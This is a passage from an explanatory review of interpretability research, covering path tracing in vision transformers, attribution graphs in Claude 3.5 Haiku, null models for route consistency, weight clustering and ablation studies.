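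For example, suppose F = w₁ × w₂, with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, so F = 2. As both activations rise from zero, the average sensitivity of F is 0.5 to w₁ and 1 to w₂. Multiplying each activation by its own sensitivity and adding the products gives 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2, which equals F. The printed formula gives (2 + 1) × (0.5 + 1) = 4.5. If the set also includes a third node with an activation of 5 and no effect on F, the sum of products stays at 2, but the printed formula gives 8 × 1.5 = 12. A search that used the printed formula could therefore select a node merely because it was very active.

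The published scores suggest that this is more than a misprint. With correct pairing, the score would equal the drop in the correct category's probability when the path is set to zero, and a probability cannot drop by more than 1. The average score for ViT-L-32 is 1.0086, even though removing the paths lowers that network's accuracy by only about five points. The program probably used the printed formula, or an output other than the probability. Either way, the scores are hard to interpret, so tests that changed the chosen nodes and measured accuracy directly are better evidence.

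### Removing and doubling the path

Wang and colleagues compared their paths with those found by two other methods. One takes the most active node in each layer. The other, Influence Pattern, comes from earlier work on language models. It looks for a chain of strongly linked nodes by multiplying the rates of change from each node to the next, as Liu and colleagues' score does. For every image, Wang's team found a path by each method, then either set the activations of its nodes to zero or doubled them.

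| Measure | How the path is selected | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-32 | MAE-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint attribution score | Most active nodes | −0.0034 | 0.0288 | −0.0065 | 0.0013 |
| | Influence Pattern | 0.0412 | 0.0841 | 0.1227 | 0.0030 |
| | Neuron path | 0.4078 | 0.6610 | 1.0086 | 0.0095 |
| Accuracy change after removal (points) | Most active nodes | +0.07 | −0.15 | +0.16 | −2.80 |
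| | Influence Pattern | −0.50 | −1.24 | −1.41 | −15.67 |
| | Neuron path | −2.40 | −3.81 | −5.28 | −26.50 |
| Accuracy change after doubling (points) | Most active nodes | −0.33 | −0.45 | −0.86 | −1.00 |
| | Influence Pattern | +0.46 | +0.83 | +1.12 | +4.15 |
| | Neuron path | +2.04 | +3.06 | +5.02 | +7.28 |

The neuron path gets the highest score because the search maximises that score, so the accuracy figures are more informative. Switching off the path's 12 nodes for each image, out of 36,864 feed-forward nodes, lowered MAE-B-16's accuracy by 26.5 points. The three supervised networks lost between 2.4 and 5.3 points, so they usually reached the right answer without the path. Removing the most active nodes hardly changed the accuracy of those three networks, which agrees with the finding in ResNet-50 that much of a network's activity has little effect on its answer.

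The search also has an advantage over the other two methods, because it uses the correct label to find nodes that raise the probability of the correct category. Doubling those nodes should therefore improve accuracy. This can't improve a classifier on new images, because the label would have to be known first. Influence Pattern, as the paper defines it, leaves out the step from the chosen node in the last layer to the answer, so it may select strongly linked chains that have little to do with the category.

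Wang and colleagues did not test the effect of removing random nodes or the node with the highest individual score in each layer. Removing the most active nodes had a small effect, which suggests that removing random ones would too. Removing the nodes with the highest individual scores would have been the natural test of their claim that nodes need to be scored jointly. Without that test, the path's larger effect could come entirely from using the label and the gradients.

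### Paths within and between categories

Wang and colleagues traced 50 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories to see whether images of one category share a path. They recorded how often each node appeared in each layer. Their plots for ViT-B-16 show that in most layers a few nodes appeared much more often than the rest, which would be unlikely if all 3,072 nodes had an equal chance of selection.

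In each plot, a dotted line joins the most frequently selected nodes of successive layers. Wang and colleagues counted selections in each layer separately, so few images may have followed the complete line, even though it looks like a pathway. They do not report how many did.

They compared categories using the cosine similarity of the counts, which is 1 when two categories use the same nodes in the same proportions and 0 when they share no nodes. For three randomly selected categories, they show examples from the 5% of categories with the most similar paths and the 5% with the least similar. Categories with similar paths tend to be similar in meaning. This is some evidence of distinctness, and of sharing between related categories, which Cook and colleagues' third test requires. However, they judge similarity in meaning by eye and give no overall figure for how closely path similarity follows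 it.

The choice of label may also make paths look similar. The search scores every goldfish image by its effect on the "goldfish" output, so a late node that feeds this output directly will tend to be selected for most of those images. Related categories may also have similar output weights, which would make the late parts of their paths similar even if the network processed the images quite differently. Tracing goldfish images towards the "lorry" output could test this. If the paths then looked like lorry paths, most of the agreement would be coming from the label.

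### Keeping only the path

In the last experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the path and removed other nodes. For each category, they used 40 images to find the nodes that appeared most often on its paths, and kept the top 1, 5, 10, 30 or 50 in each layer. They then removed between 10% and 100% of the other feed-forward nodes and tested the network on the remaining 10 images. When they kept five nodes in each of the 12 layers and removed all the others, leaving 60 of the 36,864 feed-forward nodes, the network still classified 54.1% of the images correctly.

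This is weaker evidence of self-sufficiency than it looks, because the set of surviving nodes was different for each category, as the paper's appendix explains. A goldfish image went through a network that kept only the goldfish nodes, so the choice of nodes already depended on the right answer. A set of nodes that pushed every image towards "goldfish" would score perfectly on this test. The paper did not measure how often the goldfish network labels pictures of other things "goldfish". Yu and colleagues did measure this for their VGG-16 routes.

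The effect of keeping more nodes also fits this explanation. Accuracy was highest when Wang and colleagues kept five nodes per layer and fell when they kept more, although restoring parts of a damaged network should normally help. They infer that most of the other nodes are redundant or even harmful. Alternatively, the top five may push the output most strongly towards the category, and the next 45 may dilute their effect.

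The choice of method made little difference. Keeping the five most active nodes per layer gave 53.2%, less than one percentage point below the joint score. Paths limited to six layers gave 51.8% and 52.1%. Wang and colleagues also report 67.7% for their method against 9.96% for ViT-Slim, a published pruning method. They do not state which network they used or what proportion of nodes they removed for that comparison, and they note that the small dataset limited ViT-Slim's performance.

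All of these tests left the network's attention parts and residual connection in place. These may have performed much of the remaining computation, so the 60 nodes are at most sufficient in combination with them.

### Whether the chosen nodes form a chain

A set of 12 nodes can affect a transformer's answer without any of them affecting another. Each node adds to the same running list of numbers, which the output layer uses, so each could contribute separately. The neuron path search would find such a set as readily as a chain in which each node affects the next.

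The joint score leaves out the links between the chosen nodes. It sets each chosen node directly to a fraction of its normal activation, so the node chosen in layer 6 has the same value whatever the node chosen in layer 5 does, and a strong link between them adds nothing to the score. The experiments do not test these links either, because they always change the whole path at once. Switching off the node in layer 5 and measuring the node in layer 6 would be a direct test, and it would correspond roughly to what Mishkin and Ungerleider tried to establish with crossed lesions.

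Other work on vision networks does examine such links. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) builds a circuit step by step, adding nodes that depend on each other and also respond to related things. It can find several circuits for one image, each for a different concept. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace circuits of concepts rather than nodes through vision transformers. They report that editing these concepts raised accuracy by 48.2% for the worst-performing group of images in Waterbirds, a test in which the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird. This result suggests that the traced concepts affect the answer, but it does not test whether they form separate routes.

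### Attribution graphs

Single nodes are awkward for tracing routes through language models because one node can have several meanings, the same problem that led Kowal and colleagues to trace concepts in image classifiers. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has nodes, so the concepts have to share them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for the feed-forward layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Many of its units, called features, respond to something recognisable, such as words for sports or numbers that end in 6.

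Each feature takes its input from one layer of the original model and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. Training aims to reproduce the original outputs as closely as possible while keeping few features active at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features. On average, about 235 are active on each token, which is a word or part of a word.

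Ameisen and colleagues tested the substitute for the feed-forward layers on an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. When the substitute replaced the real layers, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only half of the prompts.

To study one prompt, they make the match exact by adding the substitute's errors back as fixed terms. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine where information moves between tokens, and the divisors that the network uses to rescale its activations. The effect of one feature on another's input is then a simple product:

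A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature s, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the target t. A source with an activation of 2 and a connection strength of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the target. The target's total input is the sum of the contributions from all its sources. An attribution graph maps these contributions from the prompt to the predicted token. Unlike the neuron path score, it gives a value for every link.

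A full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use a program to remove the features and links with the least influence on the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the features and reduces the share of the model's behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth. The remaining graph can still have tens of thousands of links, so they group related features by hand and draw a simplified diagram of the groups.

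### Parallel routes for addition

The clearest example of separate routes is the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "36+59=". Features on the two numbers detect their last digits, their exact values and their approximate sizes. From there the signals follow three routes:

- One route works out the last digit. Its features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activate features for "a sum ending in 5".
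- A second route gives a rough estimate of the sum from the approximate sizes of the numbers.
- A third route has intermediate precision and helps to narrow the estimate, to a sum of about 92.

The routes then join. An approximate sum of 92 and a last digit of 5 together favour 95, the correct answer.

The addition problem partly explains why these routes need several steps. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. A detector for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both 1+4 and 2+3. Its combined input for those two problems equals its combined input for 1+3 and 2+4, because the same four numbers appear. It would therefore also become active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, whose sums are 4 and 6. No single step from the separate numbers to the answer can avoid this error, so the model needs intermediate features that respond to particular combinations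 of inputs. The task therefore requires links between layers, whereas the neuron path search assumes that each layer contributes.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes by reversing groups of features, setting each feature's activation to the negative of its normal value. Reversing the last-digit features of either number weakened the rest of the last-digit route but left the size features mostly intact. Reversing the approximate-size features weakened the size route but not the last-digit route. This resembles the double dissociation that Pohl found in monkeys, since interfering with each route had little effect on the other.

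After the reversal of "ends in 6", the model confidently gave the wrong answer, 98, as if it had kept the approximate size but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, it should have answered 92 after the reversal of "ends in 9", but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns.

The researchers found the same general arrangement across sums when they ran all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and examined the connections among features active on at least ten of them. Features for the separate numbers connected to features for combinations, which connected to features for sums. The 18-layer model had a similar structure. This is better evidence of consistency than a path traced for a few images, because it covers every problem of one type and two separately trained models.

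Other prompts also produced parallel routes. When the 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route started from the words "plays" and "sport" and favoured sports in general, while another started from the name and favoured basketball. Suppressing the starting features of either route strongly affected the answer but affected the other route less.

The three addition routes are very different from the brain's ventral and dorsal pathways. They all start from the same two numbers, are used only for addition, and merge before the model produces its answer.

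### How far the graphs match the model

The graph describes the substitute, so its routes could differ from those in the real model. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the real model and measured how other features responded. The graphs predicted the ranking of these effects fairly well (a correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). One layer after a change, the real model and the substitute had moved in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over the following layers, and the predicted sizes of the effects could become badly wrong, so the evidence for a single link is stronger than the evidence for a long route.

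Attention is a larger gap, because the graphs show what information moves from one token to another but not why attention moves it there. In the graph for a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence on the model's completion of the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influenced the attention patterns, which the graph leaves out. Their interventions also freeze these patterns, so they cannot reveal a route that works by changing them.

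The number of steps in a route also depends on the substitute used to trace it. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version of the substitute whose features contribute to only one layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version combined them into features in the first layer. The average path was 3.7 steps long in the first graph and 2.3 in the second. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it may hide a real process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other over several layers.

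The graphs also do not show that a route can work on its own. In one representative graph, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt through features, and the rest came from error terms. The simplified diagrams cover less. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how well the groups in a diagram work alone, because the diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that recognise a maths problem. The three addition routes might therefore fail if everything else were removed, even though each has a clear and separate effect.

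### Recent work on circuits in language models

A companion study by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to nine kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers at several organisations have since worked on replications and extensions, and Neuronpedia, a website for sharing such research, has collected them.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first recall the state and then that state's capital. According to *ADAG* (2026), researchers found very similar two-step circuits in Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that separately trained models can develop similar routes for the same task. However, the researchers identified both circuits by interpreting graphs by hand, and someone who expects two steps may be more likely to group the features that way.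 *ADAG* instead uses a program to sort features into 64 groups by their causes and effects, and then a language model to describe each group.

The choice of scoring method still matters. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares ways of finding the attention heads and feed-forward modules that a language model needs for tasks such as addition. It measures how well the selected parts preserve the model's performance. On addition, integrated gradients scored 1.20, while a method that needs less computation, multiplying each activation by a single gradient, scored only 0.14. The two were almost equal on several grammar tasks. The paper's own method, which learns the selection by training, scored about 1.9 on addition. Two researchers could therefore trace quite different routes for addition through the same model, and one route might preserve very little of the model's ability to add.

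## Whether layer widths explain the consistency

Much of the evidence for routes in image classifiers is that images of one class tend to select the same nodes. But a layer has a limited number of nodes, so some images will select the same one by chance, and more often in a narrow layer than in a wide one. If chance explained the agreement, a traced route would reflect the network's dimensions and not how it processes images. Calculating how much agreement to expect by chance can test this explanation.

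### Chance agreement at different widths

If a layer has n nodes and each image selects one uniformly at random, a second image matches the first with probability 1/n. Six images all agree with probability n⁻⁵, because the other five must each match the first.

| Nodes in the layer | Chance that two images agree | Chance that six images agree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 64 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 1.1 billion |
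| 128 | 1 in 128 | 1 in 34 billion |
| 256 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 512 | 1 in 512 | 1 in 35 trillion |

The sceptic is right that images are more likely to agree by chance in a narrower layer. Six images are about 33,000 times more likely to do so in a layer of 64 nodes than in a layer of 512. But those are the smallest and largest widths of the convolutional layers in VGG-16, and the probability is negligible at both.

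Lyu and colleagues reported that the main pathways of six frog images coincide at layers such as 3 and 8. If layer 3 has 128 channels, the probability that all six would coincide there by chance is about 3 in 100 billion. Counting a match at any of the 18 layers raises the probability to only about 3 in a billion, and nearly all of that comes from the three layers with 64 channels. If layer width explained the agreement, it should be most common in those three layers, but layer 8 has 256 channels.

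Lyu and colleagues show the agreement as lines on a plot with channel numbers on the vertical axis, so nearby channels could look the same. If a reader cannot tell apart channels within a span of ten, the chance that six images seem to agree in a layer of 128 channels rises to about 1 in 80,000, which is still far too low to explain the plot.

The numbers for vision transformers are similar. Wang and colleagues selected one node in each of 12 layers, with 3,072 nodes per layer. Two random paths would share 12/3,072 ≈ 0.004 nodes on average, or one node for every 256 pairs of images. If the nodes for the 50 images traced per class were random, only about a third of the layers would have a node selected twice, and about 1 layer in 500 would have a node selected three times. Wang and colleagues don't report the counts, but in their plots some nodes clearly stand out in most layers.

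Networks with the same layer widths also behave differently. ViT-B-16 and MAE-B-16 have the same widths, but their most important nodes are at nearly opposite depths. Cook and colleagues made routing more consistent across training runs by changing only the training objective.

For routes that keep many nodes per layer, chance agreement does not depend on width at all. If two routes each keep a random fraction k of the nodes, the share of their combined nodes that they have in common is about

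k / (2 − k)

The overlap expected from random selection is 1% when the routes keep 2% of the nodes, 5% when they keep 10%, and 33% when they keep half. Doubling every layer's width doesn't change these figures. The older tracing methods that Lin and colleagues compared gave overlaps of 10% to 27% for images of one class. If those routes kept 10% of the nodes, the overlaps are two to five times what random selection would produce.

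### Nodes that win for most images

All of these calculations assume that every node is equally likely to be selected, which is unlikely in a trained network. A channel that responds to plain backgrounds may win for most photographs, whatever is in them. If node i wins for a fraction pᵢ of all images, the probability that k randomly chosen images agree is

p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + pₙᵏ

This sum is smallest when all nodes are equally likely, so the figures in the table are the lowest possible values for chance agreement. The true level in a trained network could be much higher.

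Suppose one node wins for 70% of all images. It wins for both of two random images 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, whether the layer has ten nodes or 10,000. In a layer with 128 nodes, two images would then agree about as often as in a layer with two equally likely nodes. The popular node wins for all of six random images about 12% of the time (0.7⁶), so their agreement would be unremarkable.

A network that treated every class alike could easily produce both of the results Lyu and colleagues report. If each of the 18 layers had a node that won for 70% of all images, six random images would all agree in about two layers on average, even if they showed six different things. Ten random images would all agree in only about half a layer on average, so a plot of ten images would often show no complete agreement. Lyu and colleagues do not say how often each channel wins across all images, so their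 plots cannot rule this out. Comparing the six frogs with many random sets of six images from mixed classes would have been a fairer test.

The same problem affects the overlap between larger routes. Methods that score nodes by their contribution never select nodes that are inactive for the image. If the same half of the nodes were inactive for every image, a route with 10% of all nodes would contain 20% of the active ones, and two such routes chosen at random from the active nodes would overlap by 11%. Two of the overlaps in Lin and colleagues' comparison were about 10%.

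So the width argument fails, but a sceptic can replace it with an argument about popular nodes. To answer that, a null model has to keep each node's overall selection frequency. Shuffling the class labels does this:

1. Trace a route for every image in several classes, and calculate the average agreement between images of the same class.
2. Reassign the class labels to the images at random, with the same number of images per class, and calculate the average again.
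3. Repeat the shuffle many times and count how often the shuffled average is at least as high as the real one.

The shuffle moves only the labels. Each image keeps its route, so the layer widths, the popularity of each node and any links between layers stay the same. If one node wins for 70% of the images in every class, the real and shuffled agreement will both be about 49%. Suppose instead that each of ten classes has its own node, which wins for 70% of that class and almost never for the others. Images of the same class still agree about 49% of the time, but after the shuffle the figure falls to about 5%. The agreement within each class is the same in both networks, but only the second has class-specific routes.

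If the tracing method uses the label, as Wang and colleagues' search does, the experimenter should shuffle the labels first and then trace every image again towards its new label. Otherwise the true labels will have shaped the routes.

### Choices that go together across layers

Passing the label test would show that classes use different nodes, but not that the nodes in successive layers work together. Suppose that an experimenter traces 100 images of one class. In one layer, nodes a1 and a2 each win for 50 images, and in the next layer, b1 and b2 each win for 50. At least two arrangements fit these totals:

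| | b1, linked | b2, linked | b1, unlinked | b2, unlinked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| a2 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The layer totals are the same in both cases. In the linked case, a1 always goes with b1, and the class has two separate routes. In the unlinked case, a1 goes with b1 and b2 equally often, so there are no routes across the two layers, only two frequently used nodes in each.

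The average overlap between routes does not distinguish the two cases either. Over 12 layers like these, two images share six nodes on average whether or not the layers are linked. But if the layers are linked, any two images share all 12 nodes or none, whereas otherwise they usually share between four and eight. The spread of the overlaps therefore provides evidence about coherence that the average does not.

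A more direct test is to shuffle the nodes selected in one layer among the images of a class. Image 1 might receive the node selected for image 37 in that layer, while its nodes in all other layers stay the same. Every node keeps its frequency within the class, so this null model preserves the layer widths, the popular nodes and any preference for the class, and breaks only the pairing between layers. If the nodes selected in one layer predict those in other layers better in the real data than in the shuffled data, the route has some coherence across depth.

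A common measure of how well one choice predicts another is the mutual information:

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the fraction of images that select node a in one layer and node b in the other, and p(a) and p(b) are the fractions that select a and b individually. The result is 1 bit in the linked case and 0 in the unlinked case.

The raw mutual information is misleading when there are few images and many nodes. If 50 images select 50 different nodes in each layer, the node selected in the first layer appears to predict the node selected in the second perfectly. The mutual information is then about 5.6 bits, the maximum for 50 images. Every shuffled version gives the same value, so only the difference between the real and shuffled figures is informative.

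Six images are too few for this test even in a simple case. Suppose three of them select a1 and three select a2, and the next layer also splits them three and three. There are 20 ways to distribute the second layer's choices, two of which pair the nodes perfectly. A perfect pairing would therefore arise by chance 10% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

A simpler check on Wang and colleagues' data would be to count how many images follow the whole dotted line in their plots. Suppose the top node in each of the 12 layers won for 70% of goldfish images. If the layers were unrelated, only 1.4% of the images would follow the whole line, or fewer than one image in a set of 50. If the top node won for the same images in every layer, 35 of the 50 would follow it.

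A result above the shuffled level would not show that one node affects the next. In the tench photographs, for example, a1 and b1 might both respond to anglers without any strong connection between them. An experimenter could reduce this problem by shuffling only among photographs with the same composition, but those photographs would still vary in other ways. Showing that a1 affects b1 requires changing a1 and measuring b1.

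The tracing method can also create coherence. Influence Pattern searches for strongly linked chains, so its routes tend to be coherent in any network. Even a method that ignores links will find some coherence in a network with random weights, because each layer calculates its activations from the layer before, and similar input images therefore often produce similar activations in several layers. The experimenter should repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network with the same design to see whether training increased the coherence.

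### Results that also appear without training

A dispute about number sense in neural networks shows why this control is useful. Researchers had reported that a convolutional network trained to recognise objects contained nodes that responded most strongly to particular numbers of items, much like cells in monkeys. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) repeated the analysis with more images in the significance test. As images were added, the number of supposedly number-selective nodes fell rapidly, until too few remained to support the claim.

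With the original small sample, untrained networks with random weights also produced the monkey-like response curves, probably partly because the original researchers grouped the nodes by the number each preferred and averaged the responses within each group. If nodes are grouped because they responded most to images of four items, their average response will tend to peak at four, even if each node's preference is an accident of the images used. The dotted lines in Wang and colleagues' plots could mislead in a similar way.

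Some controls are much easier to pass than others. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) measured how many nodes specialise in one cluster of inputs, in networks with 4,096 nodes. The control gave each node's weights a random direction but kept their overall size. At the main threshold, at most 2.49 × 10⁻⁵ per cent of the control's active nodes (about one in four million) counted as specialised, far fewer than in the trained networks.

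That is strong evidence that training changes the directions of the weights. But with many inputs, a random direction almost never lines up closely with any particular pattern, so this null model resembles the assumption that all nodes are equally likely. A trained network could far exceed this model's predictions for many reasons, including some unrelated to routes. The measure also concerns single nodes, so it provides no evidence about links between layers.

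### Clusters in the weights

Another way to look for pathways is to search the connections, without using images, for groups of nodes that connect strongly to each other and weakly to the rest, as the areas of a brain pathway do.

The first step is to treat the network as a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, where the strength of a link is the size of the corresponding weight regardless of its sign. A standard procedure called normalised spectral clustering then looks for a division of the nodes that cuts as little link strength as possible. For two groups, the quantity it tries to keep low is

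Ncut = (strength between the groups / total strength at group 1) + (strength between the groups / total strength at group 2)

For example, suppose the links inside each group have a total strength of 9 and the links between the groups have a total strength of 2. Each group's total is 9 + 9 + 2 = 20, because each internal link is counted once at each end. Ncut is then 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. A random division into two equal halves would cut about half of each half's total link strength, so Ncut would be about 1. Dividing by each group's total prevents the procedure from getting a low score by splitting off a few weakly connected nodes.

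Trained networks typically divide into clusters more cleanly than networks with random starting weights. That comparison controls for layer widths, but training also changes the distribution of the weights. If training leaves a few strong links and many that are close to zero, the network will tend to divide into clusters wherever the strong links happen to be. A stricter comparison shuffles the trained weights within each layer, which preserves both the widths and the distribution of weights. Trained networks often, but not always, cluster better than the shuffled networks too.

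Multi-layer perceptrons (simple networks without convolution) became much more modular when researchers trained them with dropout, which switches off random nodes during training. A change in training can therefore change the clusters while the layer widths stay fixed. Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) report in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* that larger image classifiers, up to ImageNet scale, are "often highly clusterable and locally specialized".

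These clusters have some properties of a pathway. They can run through several layers, and each can contain a large share of the network, so they resemble the brain's streams more than a chain of single nodes does. But the weights show only which nodes could influence each other strongly. A cluster might be inactive for most images, or it might process every image the same way as the cluster beside it.

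*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested whether the clusters matter to what the network does. It compared clusterings based on weights with clusterings based on the nodes' activations, and clustered each network both as a whole and one layer at a time. It then compared each subcluster, the part of a cluster that lies in one layer, with random sets of the same number of nodes from that layer. This controls for both layer width and subcluster size. Removing 30 nodes from a layer of 64, for instance, will probably do more damage than removing 30 from a layer of 512, but that is as true of the random sets as of the subcluster.

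Because the comparison analyses one layer at a time, it also does not show whether the parts of a cluster in different layers do the same job. The test therefore measures specialisation within layers, and a network could pass it even if each cluster did unrelated jobs in different layers.

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* uses a similar control in language models.

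The 2025 paper groups a model's modules into communities associated with cognitive skills. It then compares training one community further with doing the same for an equally large random set of modules, all the modules, or none.

### Null models from network neuroscience

Shuffling the weights within a layer has a weakness similar to the problem of popular nodes. In a trained network, some nodes may have many strong connections and others almost none. The shuffle spreads the strong weights evenly over the layer, so the trained and shuffled networks differ in how unequally the nodes are connected as well as in how they group together.

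Modularity, a standard score in the study of networks, corrects for this. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), which looks for modules in networks trained by trial and error, gives it as

Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between nodes i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of the links at node i, and m is the total strength of all links in the network. The last factor is 1 if the two nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the null model, the strength expected between the two nodes if links formed at random but each node kept its total. If the two nodes' totals are 4 and 3 and 2m is 24, the expected strength is 0.5. An actual link of 2 exceeds that by 1.5.

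The paper notes that the usual algorithm for maximising Q has limitations when applied to neural networks, because they differ from the networks it was designed for. One difference is that neural networks have layers, which the null model ignores. A network with four equally wide layers, in which every node connects equally strongly to every node in the neighbouring layers, contains no pathways. But if the first two layers form one group and the last two another, two thirds of the link strength lies within the groups, compared with half under the null model. Q is then about 0.17, entirely because of the order of the layers.

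*A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes to fix both problems by having researchers who trace circuits in transformers borrow the null models that neuroscientists have developed for brain networks. A suitable null model should preserve the architecture, layer order, link density and number of links at each node. One simple way to build one is to pick two links between the same pair of layers, say from a to b and from c to d, and swap their ends so that a connects to d and c to b. After many swaps, every node has as many links as before and the links still join the same layers, but any grouping is gone.

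The number of links matters because well-connected nodes often connect to each other by chance, just as two popular nodes often appear on the same image's route. Neuroscientists use the term "rich club" for a set of well-connected nodes that link to each other unusually often. They divide the number of links among these nodes by the number in the null model, so a ratio of 1 means no rich club.

The paper outlines eight tests and states in advance what would count as failure. In one example, the nodes are a transformer's attention heads and the links are the measured effects of changing one head on another. The null model preserves the order of layers, the density of links between each pair of layers and the type of prompt. The claim fails if the real graph's score is no higher than the null model's, or if the score predicts the model's behaviour no better than a count of components. The second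 condition answers the width argument, because a score that reflected only the number of nodes would fail it.

*A Path Already Walked* reports no experiments, so these remain proposals. It warns that researchers can change the result through their choice of links, thresholds, prompts and null model. It recommends reporting how the result varies with the threshold and testing each finding on data that wasn't used to discover it.

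## What happens when parts of a route are removed

A route can be more consistent and coherent than any null model would predict and still make no difference to the network's answer. Removing part of the route, called ablation, tests directly whether it matters. As in the lesion experiments on monkeys, the tasks that the network then performs worse show what the missing part was needed for. Because ablation is reversible, an experimenter can also damage the same network thousands of times and measure how much harm random damage does.

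If two routes are functionally separate, removing each in turn should produce a double dissociation like Pohl's, in which removing route A impairs one task and spares another, and removing route B does the reverse. Each removal should also do more harm than removing the same number of randomly chosen nodes from the same layers.

Finding that damage impairs one function but spares another is only half of a double dissociation, and it can be misleading. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to read ten kinds of Japanese character, then switched off a random half of the 64 channels in its first layer. Accuracy fell by 30.9 points for one character and by 0.4 for another. A researcher who had traced those 32 channels as a route for the first character might have taken this result as confirmation, even though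 the channels were chosen at random.

### Faces and objects

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, tested whether a network would separate two tasks without being designed to. They trained a VGG-16 to recognise both faces and objects. The network had to distinguish 1,714 people and 423 categories of object, according to *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization* (Miao and Dobs, 2025), which later used the same network.

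Miao and Dobs ranked filters by how much their removal impaired each task, and counted the top 20% in the last convolutional layer, about 102 of 512, as that task's filters. Removing the face filters cut accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%, and removing the object filters cut accuracy on objects from 52.34% to 21.19%, relative losses of about 67% and 60%. (They report the loss on faces as 59.80 points, but their accuracies give 62.09.) Without its face filters, the network still recognised faces far better than guessing, which would be right less than 0.1% of the time, so the other filters also carried information about faces.

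Large losses are unsurprising here, because the researchers selected the filters by how much damage their removal does. A double dissociation also requires the face filters and the object filters each to matter much less for the other task. Miao and Dobs don't report accuracies for those comparisons or for removing a random 20% of the filters. One of their later results does suggest that the two sets are largely separate. They retrained the network on both tasks with the face filters switched off, then removed the original object filters, and the loss on objects was about as large as before. If the sets had overlapped heavily, many of the object filters would already have been off, so removing them should have done less damage.

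The specialisation was strongest in the last convolutional layer, so the tasks seem to share much of the network and separate late. The brain's ventral and dorsal pathways are a poor match because they split early. Both tasks also belong to the ventral pathway, so the face cells late in that pathway are a better comparison.

Dobs and colleagues also found segregation, to varying degrees, for visual categories other than faces. They tested these in case faces were unusual, since people differ from each other in subtle ways that cups and lorries do not. Training seems to produce some specialisation for many kinds of image, but how much depends on the task.

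### Recovery after damage

Miao and Dobs also tested whether the network needs these particular filters. They removed the filters either only at the start of retraining, so that training could rebuild them, or throughout. Accuracy returned to its original level or above in both cases, even when the face and object filters were both kept off throughout. It stayed low only when retraining left out the task that the removal had impaired.

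When the filters were available again, the network tended to reuse them. It returned to the object filters after retraining on objects alone or on both tasks, and it relied more on the old face filters after retraining on both. Miao and Dobs suggest that competition between tasks pushes a network back towards its earlier specialisation. They did not check which filters took over when the old ones stayed off. The network may have built a new set of face filters or spread the job over many nodes.

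Recovery after retraining shows that the same architecture can do the task without the removed filters. It doesn't show that the filters were unimportant in the original network, because retraining changes the weights. All of the lesions were in one layer, which is a larger gap for the pathway hypothesis. They show that a layer contains nodes specialised for faces, but cannot show whether those nodes depend on particular nodes in earlier layers. Miao and Dobs propose lesions across layers as future work.

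### Sparse circuits for single categories

An experimenter can also keep a route and remove the rest of the network. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) did this for all 1,000 categories that AlexNet recognises. For each category, they scored every connection by its contribution to the category's output node and then removed the lowest-scoring connections. What remains is called a circuit, a route described by its connections as well as its nodes.

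*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) found circuits for nodes inside the network, using a method that later work extended. One channel in AlexNet's third convolutional layer has 12,864 kernels (small blocks of weights) leading up to it. With all but 13 removed, the remaining circuit produced activations that closely tracked the channel's original ones.

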